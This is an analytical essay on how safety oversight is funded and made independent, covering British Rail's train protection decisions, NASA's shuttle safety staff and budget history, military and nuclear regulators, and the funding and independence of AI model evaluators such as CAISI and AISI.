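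British Rail tested automatic train protection (ATP) on two routes. The equipment worked, but in 1994 British Rail reported that fitting it everywhere would cost much more than the benefits were worth. In March 1995 the new transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, decided against fitting it everywhere, giving two main reasons in a written answer (Hansard, 1995). Accidents that ATP would prevent caused only about 3 per cent of railway deaths and injuries, excluding trespassers and suicides, and the safety authorities believed that other measures would save more lives for the money. He named several cheaper projects but committed no sum to them.

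Evans later compared the costs and benefits of ATP with those of the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), a simpler system that Britain fitted instead, and Positive Train Control, the American equivalent of ATP. The cost per death prevented can be calculated from his other figures and counts injuries as fractions of a death.

| | British ATP | British TPWS | American Positive Train Control |
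|---|---|---|---|
| Year of the figures | 1994 | 2002 | about 2009 |
| Cost | £482m | £550m | $13,205m |
| Value of deaths and injuries prevented | £25m | £59m | $473m |
| Value of damage and disruption prevented | £32m | £40m | $201m |
| Benefits as a share of cost | 12% | 18% | 5% |
| Official value of preventing one death | £0.784m | £1.25m | $6.0m |
| Cost per death prevented | about £14m | about £11m | about $165m |

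For ATP, £25 million of prevented casualties, at £784,000 per death, is equivalent to preventing about 32 deaths. Subtracting the £32 million of avoided damage from the cost leaves £450 million, or about £14 million for each death prevented, 18 times the official value. British Rail's figures discounted future benefits at 8 per cent a year, a high rate that makes a death prevented in ten years count for less than half of one prevented now. If the benefits arrived evenly over 20 years and the cost stayed the same, a 3 per cent rate would raise the benefits from £57 million to about £86 million, still less than a fifth of the cost. Evans also thinks the 1994 cost looks too low.

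Three crashes then occurred that ATP could have prevented. In 1996 a train passed a red signal near Watford and another train hit it, killing one person and injuring 69. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) concluded that working ATP would have prevented the collision. In 1997 a crash at Southall, in west London, killed seven people on one of the two trial routes, where the ATP equipment was not yet fully operational. In October 1999 a Thames Trains driver passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove, also in west London, and hit an express almost head-on, killing 31 people.

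Many people took these deaths as proof that the government had been wrong to put cost first. The Independent noted that Hidden's recommendations had still not been carried out after 11 years, and that later inquiries kept suggesting that following them would have saved lives. In the case of Southall, it is hard to answer this criticism by pointing to cost, because British Rail had already paid for the trial equipment.

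After Ladbroke Grove, Evans told BBC News (1999) that the decision had still been correct. Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the crash, found that Thames Trains had acted reasonably when it chose in 1998 not to fit ATP to its trains, according to Railway Gazette. The three crashes killed 39 people. If the railway had spent the £482 million in time to prevent those crashes and no others, it would have paid about £12 million for each death prevented. This figure leaves out injuries, damage and later crashes, but it shows why the deaths did not change the minds of the economists, who had never claimed that ATP would save no one.

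### The cheaper system

TPWS brakes a train that passes a red signal or approaches one too fast, but does not monitor the train continuously. According to London Review of Books' *Delays that kill*, TPWS cannot safely stop a train travelling faster than about 75 miles an hour, so it would probably have prevented the Ladbroke Grove crash but not the one at Southall. Railtrack expected TPWS to prevent about 65 per cent of accidents caused by trains passing red signals, at around a fifth of the cost of ATP. The industry later estimated that TPWS would remove over 80 per cent of the risk that ATP would (Hansard, 2002).

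Regulations made in 1999 required railways to fit TPWS by the end of 2003 wherever ATP was not reasonably practicable. Evans puts the cost of TPWS, the cheap alternative, at £550 million, more than the £482 million forecast for ATP in 1994. The two sums are in different years' prices and only the ATP figure is discounted, so they do not prove that TPWS cost more. But they make it hard to believe both the ATP forecast and the early forecast that TPWS would cost a fifth as much.

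TPWS also failed the usual value-for-money test, with benefits worth 18 per cent of its cost. Parliament avoided the question of whether it was reasonably practicable by requiring it in regulations. In the United States, Congress ordered railways to install Positive Train Control after a 2008 crash in California killed 25 people, although official analysts put the safety benefits at a twentieth of the cost. Evans finds that when governments disregard such analyses on the railways, they usually buy more safety than the analyses would justify. This counts against the view that finance officials generally underfund safety work, at least where the public can picture the accident. The pattern may not hold for work that the public never hears about.

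TPWS seems to have worked. Evans knew of no fatal accident between its installation and early 2012 that ATP would have prevented. That success weakened the case for a better system. Railway Gazette's *Law may impose ETCS in Britain* reported that a joint inquiry led by Lord Cullen and Professor John Uff had called for full ATP by 2008 on all routes where trains exceed 160 kilometres an hour. The industry replied in 2002 that, because TPWS already prevented most of the deaths, an accelerated programme would cost £75 million for each further life saved. It also argued that the disruption would push passengers onto the roads, where more of them would die.

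The government accepted the industry's case. An economic review for HSE also found that the inquiry's timetable was inappropriate, but it found that the industry's analysis had many weaknesses and seriously misstated some of the important effects. So the officials may have reached the right decision using poor figures. An outside reviewer who can check only the final cost per death would not have noticed that the figures were poor.

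### When no one knows the probability

British Rail's analysis left out the largest possible accidents. In its 1994 report, British Rail acknowledged that the worst crash automatic train protection would have prevented had killed seven people, but that a crash killing ten times as many was easy to imagine. It called the issue crucial but said "there seemed no ready way in which it could be quantified". In 1999, a train crash at Ladbroke Grove killed 31 people.

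Riddington and colleagues, whose work grew out of research for the joint inquiry, tried to add such disasters back into the estimates. They studied the busy stretch of line from London Paddington west to Didcot. They ran a computer simulation of 25 years of accidents 1,000 times, drawing the number of accidents each year at random around an average rate. They drew the severity of each accident from a distribution of 480 cases, 400 of which involved no death or major injury.

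Under the assumptions they thought most likely, the benefits of ATP exceeded its costs in 47.9 per cent of the runs. Their abstract says over 50 per cent, which is true only under more favourable assumptions. The median result was a loss of £0.6 million, but the average was a gain of £10.8 million, because in a few runs ATP prevented a disaster. An official would therefore buy the system if judging by the average, but not if judging by the median.

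Including large crashes in the simulation was not enough by itself to reverse the decision. With those crashes still included, ATP lost £2.25 million on average when the researchers used a discount rate of 8 per cent, a shorter life for the equipment and fewer missed signals. Their more favourable result also valued each life at £2.5 million, well above the official figure at the time. It covers one crowded route, while Evans's figures cover the whole network, so both may be right. Mawhinney himself accepted in 1995 that ATP might be justified on parts of the network.

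Their distribution shows that an estimate can depend heavily on very few events. Only one of the 480 cases falls in the largest class, between 25 and 50 deaths, but it accounts for about 15 per cent of all the casualties. If it had killed 150 people instead, the expected casualties per accident would have been about 45 per cent higher. The railway at least had long records of missed signals and crashes from which to estimate the rest.

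Engineers without such records can break an accident into steps and estimate the chance of each, but the errors multiply. If an accident requires five failures, and the estimate for each could be too low by a factor of two, the estimate for the whole accident could be too low by a factor of 32.

Suppose a safety measure costs £10 million a year and is meant to prevent an accident that would kill 100 people. At £2 million per death, the accident would cost £200 million, so the measure is worth buying if it lowers the annual chance of the accident by more than 5 percentage points. If one engineer estimates a reduction of 0.1 points and another estimates 10, the measure is worth either £200,000 or £20 million a year, and the formula provides no way to tell which engineer is right. Anyone who applies these methods to AI faces the same problem.

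The calculation still helps both engineers see what they disagree about. But it no longer gives a finance official an independent check on them, because the official has to get the probability from the engineers, who can inflate it as easily as the cost.

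## The view that control of the money matters more than the amount

Some accident investigators think the size of a safety budget matters less than who controls it. They argue that a safety team will tend to go easy on the people it checks if those people can cut its funds, whether the team has £2 million or £20 million. The same can happen when the money comes from those people's superiors, who may be just as keen for the project to go ahead.

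Applying this view to a particular body requires knowing who pays it, who can stop paying it, and who must act on what it finds. These can be different people. British law requires a driver to have the car tested for roadworthiness every year and to repair it if it fails, but the driver pays the garage that does the test and can look for a more lenient one the next year.

### Safety staff who depended on their customers

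For most of NASA's history, its safety staff depended for funding on the programmes they checked. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces this back to the early 1960s, when the human spaceflight programme funded NASA's reliability office. After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices, but their funding was still tied to the programmes they oversaw. In 1986, the commission that investigated the *Challenger* accident asked for an independent safety office. NASA created one at its headquarters, but safety staff at its field centres still got most of their funding from the activities they were supposed to oversee. Federal auditors called for central funding in 1990, but NASA did not adopt it.

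By 2003 a programme "bought" safety services from a centre's safety organisation, and how much it could buy depended on its budget. Suppose the shuttle programme pays for 40 of a centre's 50 safety engineers. If they insist on a test that delays a launch, the programme manager may pay for only 35 next year. The manager doesn't have to threaten them, because they can work this out for themselves. The board thought cost and schedule pressures could influence safety decisions in this way without anyone intending it.

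Responsibilities for safety also overlapped. One division chief at the Johnson Space Center organised a safety review before each launch on behalf of headquarters and also advised the shuttle programme on safety, so he was supposed to independently assess his own work.

Safety staff attended the meetings about the foam that struck *Columbia* during its last launch, but they said very little. The accident investigation board attributed this to "a lack of capability and resources independent of the Shuttle Program". This means they lacked both independence and capacity, but people who cite the board in favour of independence sometimes leave out the lack of capacity.

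### The authority the investigators wanted

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Recommendations* called for an independent technical authority to set the shuttle's technical standards. Only this authority could grant a waiver, which is permission to fly despite an unmet requirement. It would also run the systems for reporting hazards, verify that each shuttle was ready to launch, and decide which events counted as anomalies.

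The power to define an anomaly mattered because shuttle managers had come to treat foam strikes as a maintenance matter, much as earlier engineers had grown used to damaged O-rings. Under the board's plan, the managers could not have made that judgement themselves. The aviation journalist Warwick quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

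NASA headquarters would directly fund the authority, which would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. This would move control of the money up a level but keep it inside NASA, whose leaders also wanted the shuttle to fly. The board added one outside check by asking NASA to report its progress to Congress every year as part of the budget review.

The board took its models from organisations with better safety records. In the US Navy's submarine programmes, the people responsible for technical requirements are separate from the managers responsible for cost and schedule. The director of the Navy's reactor programme serves at least eight years, which makes it harder to remove a director for being difficult. The Navy had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. The Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit that checks Air Force rockets before launch, also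 seemed to do well. The board gives a failure rate of 2.9 per cent for those launches and 14.6 per cent for commercial ones.

These comparisons are suggestive, but the organisations differ in much more than who pays their safety staff. A submarine reactor and a space shuttle fail in different ways, and the Air Force may have used more reliable rockets than commercial customers did.

An economist of Niskanen's school would also worry that a body that can demand precautions without having to consider their cost has no reason to stop at the sensible ones. The board wanted the authority to have an equal voice with the programme managers, but the sole power to grant waivers comes close to a veto. Someone at headquarters would probably have to settle the hard cases.

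### What NASA set up

NASA had to produce only a detailed plan for the authority before the shuttle could fly again. In January 2004 the Return to Flight Task Group (2004), which monitored NASA's response to the board, found that the authority was still being planned and was "a long time away from evaluation".

NASA gave the power to individual engineers by issuing them warrants. Some warrants covered a whole system, such as the orbiter, and others covered a discipline, such as thermal protection. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *First Quarterly Report for 2005* (2005) records that by January 2005 NASA had issued 25 warrants to 18 people. NASA had identified about 70 areas that needed a warrant holder and expected there might eventually be 150.

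The panel was very positive about this progress and thought NASA was funding its safety initiatives properly. But it noted that the warrant holders still worked in their original organisations and that it was unclear how they would keep their autonomy there. An engineer may have the formal power to refuse a waiver but still depend on the programme's managers for promotion.

On this view, the panel's own praise deserves some suspicion, because NASA's administrator appointed its members and NASA's safety office provided its staff and its budget of $555,000 a year. But two of those members, Dan Crippen and Amy Donahue, also sat on the Return to Flight Task Group, and in August 2005 they signed an annex to its final report that bluntly criticised NASA. Crippen, Daniel and colleagues (2005), in *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report*, argued that judging the recommendations one at a time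 gave too favourable a picture of NASA's efforts. According to Harwood (2005), in *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management*, seven of the group's 26 members blamed poor leadership and described an erosion of engineering rigour.

The group's chairmen were more confident. They thought the group could disband, even though the shuttle *Discovery* had shed dangerous foam at its launch in July and NASA had grounded the fleet again. Coppinger reported that one of the chairmen, Thomas Stafford, suggested the new technical authority could take over the monitoring.

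NASA also created an Engineering and Safety Center to test and review any of its programmes. This addressed Vaughan's criticism that safety staff before the *Challenger* accident could not run their own tests.

The later flight record is weak evidence of whether the reforms worked. NASA flew the shuttle 22 more times after *Columbia* without losing another. Even if the risk had stayed at two losses in 113 flights, the chance of 22 flights without a loss would have been about two in three.

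### The British military regulator

Britain made a similar change after the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, recommended a single regulator for the airworthiness of all military aircraft. It would report directly to one of the most senior civil servants in the Ministry of Defence, bypassing the air force and the officials who buy its equipment. In *Nimrod Review*, Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed the government's decision to put a three-star officer in charge and to accept 80 of his 84 recommendations. The new regulator, the Military Aviation Authority, opened in April 2010, about five months after his report.

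One of the four recommendations that the government rejected was that the regulator take over the release of aircraft to service, according to Toy (2014), a senior official there. This release is the formal permission for the armed forces to fly a type of aircraft. The Columbia board had wanted its technical authority to verify that each shuttle was ready to launch. The British regulator can write and enforce the rules, but it does not sign the release.

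The regulator is part of the ministry that operates the aircraft, so it is independent of the squadrons but not of the ministry itself. Haddon-Cave therefore recommended an outside audit. The Military Aviation Authority's *MAA External Audit Panel report 2014 (MEAP 14)* page describes audits in 2012 and 2014, the second of which checked how the authority had responded to the first. An auditor can make it harder for a ministry to hide a cut to the regulator's budget, though it cannot prevent the cut.

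### Regulators that the industry pays for

Another way to protect a safety body is to require the industry by law to fund it. The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses and inspects reactors, is funded this way. Its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026) explains that the commission must recover about 100 per cent of its budget from fees, apart from certain excluded activities. The commission charges service fees for specific work, such as reviewing an application, and then sets annual fees to recover the rest.

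The American Nuclear Society's *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (2026) gives the figures that the commission proposed in March:

| | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|
| Total budget requested | $971.5m |
| Excluded from fees | about $152m |
| To recover from service fees | $189.4m |
| To recover from annual fees | $630.3m |

Fees cover about 84 per cent of the total, and more than three-quarters of the fee income comes from annual fees. Under the final rule, the owner of an operating power reactor pays about $5.9 million a year, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees*.

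The commission requests money through the usual budget process, Congress decides the total, and its fees are based on that total, so the commission cannot give itself a larger budget by raising them. The March figures used the president's request only because Congress had not yet passed a full-year appropriation.

Critics of industry fees fear *regulatory capture*, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. But a single company has little leverage over the nuclear commission, because the company must pay and cannot switch to another regulator. The commission also gains nothing by billing unnecessary hours, since higher service fees only reduce the annual fees needed to reach the same total.

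The industry as a whole has more leverage. If Congress cut the commission's budget by $50 million, the fees companies pay would fall by about the same amount. The companies would save nearly all of the money, which gives them a good reason to lobby for the cut. A budget official who wants to reduce the deficit would gain little from it, because taxpayers would save almost nothing.

The president can influence the fees too. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission told the Senate in June that the 2026 rule set fixed caps on service fees because an executive order had directed it. The commission said the caps would make costs more predictable and its work more efficient. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), an advocacy group, had disputed that the proposal would do this and pointed out that the law limits the commission's power to reduce fees.

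Suppose a reactor review needs 10,000 hours and the cap covers 8,000. Unless the law excludes the other 2,000 hours, other licence holders will presumably pay for them through their annual fees. The reviewers may also come under pressure to finish in 8,000 hours, which would have the same effect as a budget cut.

### Who pays to check AI companies

Taxpayers fund CAISI, so AI companies cannot cut its budget, but they can avoid an unwelcome test by refusing to give CAISI access to their models. The owner of a nuclear reactor cannot refuse access in this way. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* explains that CAISI assesses American companies' models under voluntary agreements, and that nobody in the companies or the federal government has a legal duty to listen to it.

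The government can also influence CAISI without changing its budget. In June 2026, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, according to Transformer. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) describes how the White House later asked CAISI staff to report informally to one of its offices. Some critics feared this would compromise CAISI's findings, while others hoped it would bring the center more money. Anyone who thinks control matters more than the amount would not think extra money made up for more White House control.

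Evaluators are more exposed to financial pressure when the company they evaluate invites and pays them. Suppose an evaluation firm earns $8 million of its $10 million income from one AI company. A report that delays that company's next model could cost the firm that $8 million. If five AI companies each paid $2 million into a common fund instead, and an outside body chose the evaluators, no company could punish a report by hiring someone else. A company could still leave the fund unless the law required it to pay, as it requires nuclear companies to do.

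In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to embed outside evaluators in their companies. Embedded evaluators should learn far more than visitors who test a finished model. But the companies can withdraw these voluntary promises, which do not commit them to act on what the evaluators find. NASA's safety staff were also embedded, and they kept quiet in important meetings.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. A legal requirement means a company must have an auditor, but if the company can choose and pay its own, it can still replace a strict auditor with a lenient one.

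A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would partly address this by having CAISI license and oversee the auditors. An auditor with a reputation for leniency might then lose its licence. According to Transformer, leading AI companies would need a licensed auditor under the draft but would not have to follow its recommendations. A company could still release a model after its auditor had said the safety tests were inadequate.

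### Independence without enough staff

Critics of this view reply that independence does little for a body with too few people to do the work. The Columbia board's own findings support them. It listed "chronic understaffing" among the reasons NASA's safety organisation could not do its job, and found that the manager in charge of shuttle safety had a safety staff of one. The Aerospace Corporation, which the board used as a model, had about 2,200 technical staff. The organisations the board compared with NASA were more independent, but at least this one also had a large staff, so the board could not show which had made the difference.

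Suppose an independent authority has two engineers and receives 400 waiver requests a year, each of which takes three days to study. Studying them all would take 1,200 working days, and the engineers have about 440 between them. They can study about 147 requests properly, and the authority must either delay the rest or sign them without reading them.

When a safety body has too few staff to keep up with its work, the effect depends on its powers. If nothing can launch without its signature, the backlog delays the programme, which gives the programme's managers a reason to request more staff for it, but also to press it to sign faster. If it can only advise, the managers can go ahead without its advice, and nobody outside may notice that it is short of staff. Formal power can therefore help a safety body get money, though a larger budget does not by itself give it that power.

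NASA now has too few staff. In its latest annual report, released in February 2026, the agency's safety panel warned of connected pressures involving staff losses, unstable budgets and technical authority, according to Military Aerospace's *NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems* (2026). SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reports that budget cuts will reduce NASA's staff to its smallest size since 1960, and that the panel thinks the agency is losing the technical oversight it needs for its Moon missions.

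In AI, the best comparison is between CAISI and AISI, two government bodies that cannot order a company to do anything. By Transformer's count, AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. OpenAI's published safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have found some that the companies did not list, and AISI also has closer ties to the rest of its government. Even so, money and staff are a more obvious explanation for the difference than formal powers, which neither body has.

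## Are engineers' estimates cut? The space shuttle and the record of budget requests

American agencies seldom get all the money they ask Congress for. In *The Power of the Purse* (1966), the political scientist Richard Fenno followed 36 bureaus from 1947 to 1962 and found that the House Appropriations Committee cut about three-quarters of their requests. It approved most of the rest unchanged and raised fewer than one in ten.

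Davis, Dempster and Wildavsky looked for the rules behind such decisions in *A Theory of the Budgetary Process* (1966). They used figures for 56 non-military agencies from 1947 to 1963, and found that simple equations described most of them well. The simplest pair is:

*request = β × last year's appropriation + a random amount*

*appropriation = α × this year's request + a random amount*

β is typically above 1 and α is slightly below 1. Suppose β is 1.10 and α is 0.95. An agency that received $100 million last year asks for $110 million and gets $104.5 million. The year after, it asks for about $115 million and gets $109.2 million. Congress cuts every request by 5 per cent, yet the agency's budget grows by 4.5 per cent a year.

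Later studies found a less regular pattern. Natchez and Bupp (1973) studied the Atomic Energy Commission and found that its programmes had large gains and losses even while its total budget stayed steady, so a testing programme could shrink while its agency grew. LeLoup and Moreland (1978) obtained the amounts that agencies in the Department of Agriculture had first requested from the department. The department and the budget office had cut these requests much more heavily than Congress cut what was left. Agencies that asked for large increases received the largest cuts but also tended to grow fastest.

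All these studies measure requests, not what the engineers thought the work required, so they cannot show how much of a request was padding. Finding that out requires the private papers of both sides, and historians have many of them for the space shuttle. *The Space Shuttle Decision* (Heppenheimer 1999), a history published by NASA, reconstructs the bargaining from memos, private notes and later interviews. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gives a shorter account, taken mostly from a 1986 article by the historian John Logsdon. Heppenheimer also uses Logsdon's interviews, so the two accounts are not fully independent.

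### The shuttle NASA wanted

As the Moon landings ended, NASA wanted a reusable spacecraft. Its preferred design had two piloted, winged stages. A booster somewhat larger than a Boeing 747 would carry the orbiter partway up and then fly back to a runway. Each flight would be cheap because NASA would throw nothing away, but one estimate put the development cost at $9.92 billion, with $2.34 billion in the most expensive year. NASA's entire budget was then about $3.3 billion a year.

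Budget officials asked whether the shuttle would save money compared with the Titan III, an existing rocket that could fly only once. They discounted future savings at up to 10 per cent a year, an even higher rate than British Rail later used for ATP. Heppenheimer reproduces their comparison from August 1969, from which these three cases come:

| Flights a year | Shuttle's saving, undiscounted | Saving at 10% | Rate at which the shuttle breaks even |
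|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | $6.0bn | −$0.2bn | 9% |
| 40 | $2.0bn | −$0.9bn | 5% |
| 28 | $0.5bn | −$1.3bn | 1.5% |

The shuttle narrowly failed a strict test of value for money even at 55 flights a year, so NASA had a strong reason to forecast as many flights as it could. NASA then argued that the shuttle should launch every American civilian, military and commercial payload, which would take about 50 flights a year.

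It also argued that the shuttle would make satellites cheaper to build, since astronauts could repair them. Robert Lindley, the NASA engineering director in charge of the early economic studies, collected estimates of these savings from colleagues. One of them, Joseph McGolrick, recalled in 1984 that people had objected that the savings were "not knowable", but Lindley had charmed them into giving him figures.

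### The ceiling

NASA first requested $220 million for the shuttle for fiscal 1972. OMB, which had replaced the Bureau of the Budget in July 1970, cut this to $195 million and then to $105 million. Fenno's method would not have counted either cut, because it starts from the president's request to Congress.

The more important limit came in May 1971, when OMB proposed capping NASA's total spending at $3.2 billion a year for the next five years. Heppenheimer writes that George Low, NASA's deputy administrator, responded with a plan that limited the shuttle to $1 billion a year of this. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board says that NASA was told to count on at most $5 billion over five years for any new development. On either account, the shuttle's budget could cover only about half the cost of the fully reusable design.

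OMB's reasons concerned both the shuttle and the rest of the budget. Its deputy director, Caspar Weinberger, told President Nixon that August that NASA's whole budget fell in the 28 per cent of federal spending that the government could control. "In short we cut it because it is cuttable," he wrote. He thought this was a bad reason and asked Nixon to protect NASA, and Nixon agreed. The memo is unusually direct evidence that officials were cutting a technical budget without judging the work to be worth less.

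By the autumn, NASA's contractors had new designs with a simpler booster for between $4.1 billion and $5.2 billion. OMB's staff were suspicious because NASA had apparently halved the cost in six months and given up very little. Two of them, Daniel Taft and John Sullivan, suggested a limit of $3 billion to $4 billion, writing that "we have not yet begun to see what they could achieve". A reviewer who expects padding would reason this way. But an agency under pressure can also lower an estimate by becoming more optimistic. OMB suspected this too, and told Nixon in December that NASA's figures might be about 50 per cent too low.

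OMB therefore wanted NASA to build a smaller shuttle, with a cargo bay 10 feet wide and 30 feet long instead of 15 by 60. It would have cost $4 billion to $5 billion and carried about 80 per cent of the payloads. The Titan III would have launched the few largest.

### What the cut improved

The search for savings produced the shuttle's large external tank. Liquid hydrogen is bulky for its weight, so carrying it inside the orbiter made the orbiter huge. Grumman, one of the contractors, found that moving the hydrogen into throwaway tanks would cut the development cost from $7.8 billion to $6.5 billion and very slightly lower the cost of each flight. NASA's engineers then moved the liquid oxygen outside as well.

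NASA had been paying for studies of throwaway tanks since 1970, so the idea predated the ceiling, but the ceiling made it hard to refuse. The change also removed the danger that hydrogen leaking from an internal tank could collect under the orbiter's skin and explode. A leak from an external tank would be easier to detect and would mostly blow away. But the external tank created a different danger, foam breaking off its surface, which fatally damaged *Columbia* in 2003.

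Charles Donlan, who directed the shuttle programme at the time, did not regret losing the fully reusable design. Engineers had never found a way for the booster's pilots to escape, and a slight scratch could ruin the metal heat shield. He said in 1983 that after a hard look at the design they had concluded they could not build it "in this century", and he thanked God for the pressure to drop it. He was defending a programme he had run, but his objections are specific. If OMB had granted the full $10 billion, NASA might have built a more dangerous vehicle or failed to build one.

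### How NASA kept the large cargo bay

James Fletcher, NASA's administrator, would not accept OMB's small shuttle even after Nixon had approved it. A large cargo bay suited NASA's plans for a space station, and the Air Force wanted one for its satellites. The Air Force also wanted the shuttle to be able to steer 1,100 nautical miles to one side while returning to Earth, which required large triangular wings and more heat protection.

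Heppenheimer found that these requirements were less firm than OMB knew. In October 1971 the deputy secretary of defense, David Packard, told Fletcher over lunch that he was uneasy about them. Packard thought the steering requirement might be artificial and could easily change, and the two men agreed that the payload weight was somewhat arbitrary. Fletcher did not tell OMB, and he saved a smaller bay as a concession to offer later in the bargaining.

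NASA's chief budget officer, William Lilly, also controlled what OMB could learn by ordering that all the agency's answers to OMB go through him. He refused questions from officials including William Niskanen, then head of OMB's evaluation division, whose book on bureaus that exploit their knowledge of costs appeared that year. Donald Rice, the OMB official responsible for NASA, got around Lilly by talking privately to contractors. He came back with an estimate of $4 billion, but Low worked out that it omitted the contractor's profit and NASA's own support costs.

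At the end of December, NASA offered OMB a choice of five shuttle sizes. NASA estimated that the smallest, which OMB had proposed, would cost $4.7 billion to develop, and the largest $5.5 billion. The largest could carry more than twice the weight for 17 per cent more money, so the small shuttle looked like poor value. OMB's director, George Shultz, chose the largest on 3 January 1972. Lilly recalled that during the meeting Shultz telephoned the economist Oskar Morgenstern, whose firm was working for NASA, to check the case, and that NASA had made sure Morgenstern was ready for the call. Shultz thus made his decision using cost estimates from the agency he was reviewing and advice from its contractor.

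### The boosters

Shultz had approved the size but held NASA to $5.5 billion, and NASA had still not chosen the boosters. It preferred liquid fuel, partly because its Marshall centre in Alabama built liquid-fuelled rockets and needed the work. Taft, at OMB, pressed for solid-fuel boosters, since the Air Force already flew them and knew what they cost. By March NASA's estimates had moved:

| Estimate | Boosters | All development | Each flight |
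|---|---|---|---|
| January, liquid fuel fed by gas pressure | $1,390m | $5,500m | $7.7m |
| March, liquid fuel fed by gas pressure | $1,400m | $6,210m | $9.3m |
| March, liquid fuel fed by pumps | $1,080m | $5,880m | $8.6m |
| March, solid fuel | $350m | $5,150m | $10.4m |

The cost of the design behind the January promise had risen 13 per cent in ten weeks, mainly because the orbiter had become more expensive. On the estimates at the time, only solid boosters fitted under the ceiling. NASA's centres recommended them at the end of February, and Fletcher told the White House. OMB never ordered NASA to use solid fuel, but Heppenheimer is surely right that NASA would have chosen liquid if it had been free to.

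By the March figures, NASA saved money by choosing solid boosters for the shuttle. They cost $730 million less to develop than the pump-fed design and $1.8 million more per flight, so the choice would have lost money only after about 400 flights, and the shuttle flew 135 times. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board nevertheless cites the boosters as an example of saving money early and paying for it later.

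The choice is harder to defend on safety. A solid rocket cannot be shut down once lit. McDonnell Douglas, a contractor that favoured solid boosters, had reviewed 2,128 firings of solid motors for NASA and found 13 failures relevant to the shuttle. At that rate, one of the shuttle's two boosters would fail about once in 82 flights, or every 20 months at 50 flights a year. The company expected design changes to prevent most such failures, and thought the crew could usually abort if one occurred, except when hot gas burned through the casing next to the fuel tank or the orbiter. It identified the joints between segments, the kind of joint that failed on *Challenger* in 1986, as a particular hazard, and recommended thicker insulation and two O-rings at each one.

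NASA therefore had a written warning about the hazard before it chose the solid boosters, and the budget strongly favoured that choice. A liquid booster might not have been safer, because the gas-pressure design would have been the first of its kind, with faults no one had yet had a chance to discover.

### Cuts that NASA made itself

The final estimate of $5.15 billion came from Lilly, a finance official at NASA. Dale Myers, who ran human spaceflight at the agency, insisted he could accept nothing below $5.34 billion, but Low sided with Lilly and persuaded Myers to accept the lower figure. Both figures were already under OMB's limit of $5.5 billion, so OMB had not asked for this $190 million cut. It is the clearest recorded case of someone overruling the responsible manager's estimate.

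The $5.15 billion included $260 million for extra rockets that might have helped a crew abort a launch. Sullivan, the OMB economist, wrote that the justification "seems weak", and the rockets soon disappeared from the design. His doubts may have contributed to their removal, but the ceiling had room for the rockets and for Myers's higher figure as well.

NASA also accepted a shuttle without a crew escape system. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board attributes this to NASA's belief that the shuttle would be far safer than any earlier spacecraft. NASA tested the main parts separately on the ground and relied on calculations to certify the whole. The shuttle carried astronauts on its first flight to orbit, whereas NASA had first flown earlier spacecraft without a crew. A tight budget would discourage an uncrewed test flight, but the board does not give money as the reason.

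### How the forecasts turned out

The board's figures allow a comparison of NASA's promises with what had happened by the end of 1985, when four orbiters were flying:

| | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flights a year | 50 | 9, in 1985 |
| Preparing an orbiter to fly again | 10 working days | 67 days on average |
| Cost per flight, in 1971 dollars | $7.7m | $52.9m |
| Development cost, in 1971 dollars | $5.15bn | $5.9bn |

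The board pairs the $7.7 million cost per flight with the $5.15 billion development cost, as if NASA had promised both for the same vehicle. According to Heppenheimer, the $7.7 million estimate was for the January design with liquid boosters. The March estimate for the design with solid boosters, which NASA built, was $10.4 million. The actual cost per flight was therefore about five times the forecast rather than seven, which is still a very large error.

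OMB's staff and an outside panel of scientists and engineers had been right to doubt the savings. The panel, led by Alexander Flax, the president of a Pentagon think tank, reported to the White House in October 1971. It calculated that if the shuttle flew 40 times a year for 13 years, launches would cost $3.6 billion less than with existing rockets. If each flight cost twice the forecast, the saving would fall to $780 million. According to Heppenheimer, one of the panel's staff thought that people who talked about 60 flights a year must have been "on hemp". But the sceptics were also too hopeful. The lowest rate in the budget office's 1969 comparison was 28 flights a year, three times as many as the shuttle flew in its best year.

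The sceptics' forecasts were less accurate for development costs. Flax's panel expected NASA's estimates to be 30 to 50 per cent too low, though for an earlier version of the design, and OMB gave a similar warning. The actual overrun was about 15 per cent, which is small for such a complicated project. NASA's engineers could apparently predict the cost of building a shuttle much better than the cost of running one. The overrun may have been small partly because NASA left out an escape system and a test flight without a crew, which would have raised the cost.

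### Was safety cut?

NASA oversold the shuttle, though this may not be why Nixon approved it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thinks he cared more about jobs in important states before the 1972 election and about keeping Americans in space. The forecasts caused harm later, when NASA tried to meet them. As late as 1985, it was aiming for 24 flights a year by 1989, which added to the schedule pressure that Vaughan describes.

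It is less clear that anyone cut safety. OMB cut the shuttle programme's budget, and the papers contain no engineers' estimate of what it would cost to make the shuttle safe, so nobody can say how far the approved budget fell short. The cut ruled out one design with serious dangers but pushed NASA towards boosters with a known weakness. NASA itself then took a further $190 million off the estimate.

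The board's main criticism of the design is that a shuttle meant to be "all things to all people" was bound to be riskier than one with more realistic goals. This supports OMB's staff more than NASA, because the staff had asked for a shuttle that did less. By NASA's own figures, the smaller shuttle would have cost $800 million less than the $5.5 billion Shultz allowed for the large one, and that money could have paid for a reserve, more testing or a means of escape. But OMB wanted the smaller shuttle in order to spend less. It had not offered NASA the difference and would probably have kept it.

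## The United States AI testing centre: what was asked for and what was given

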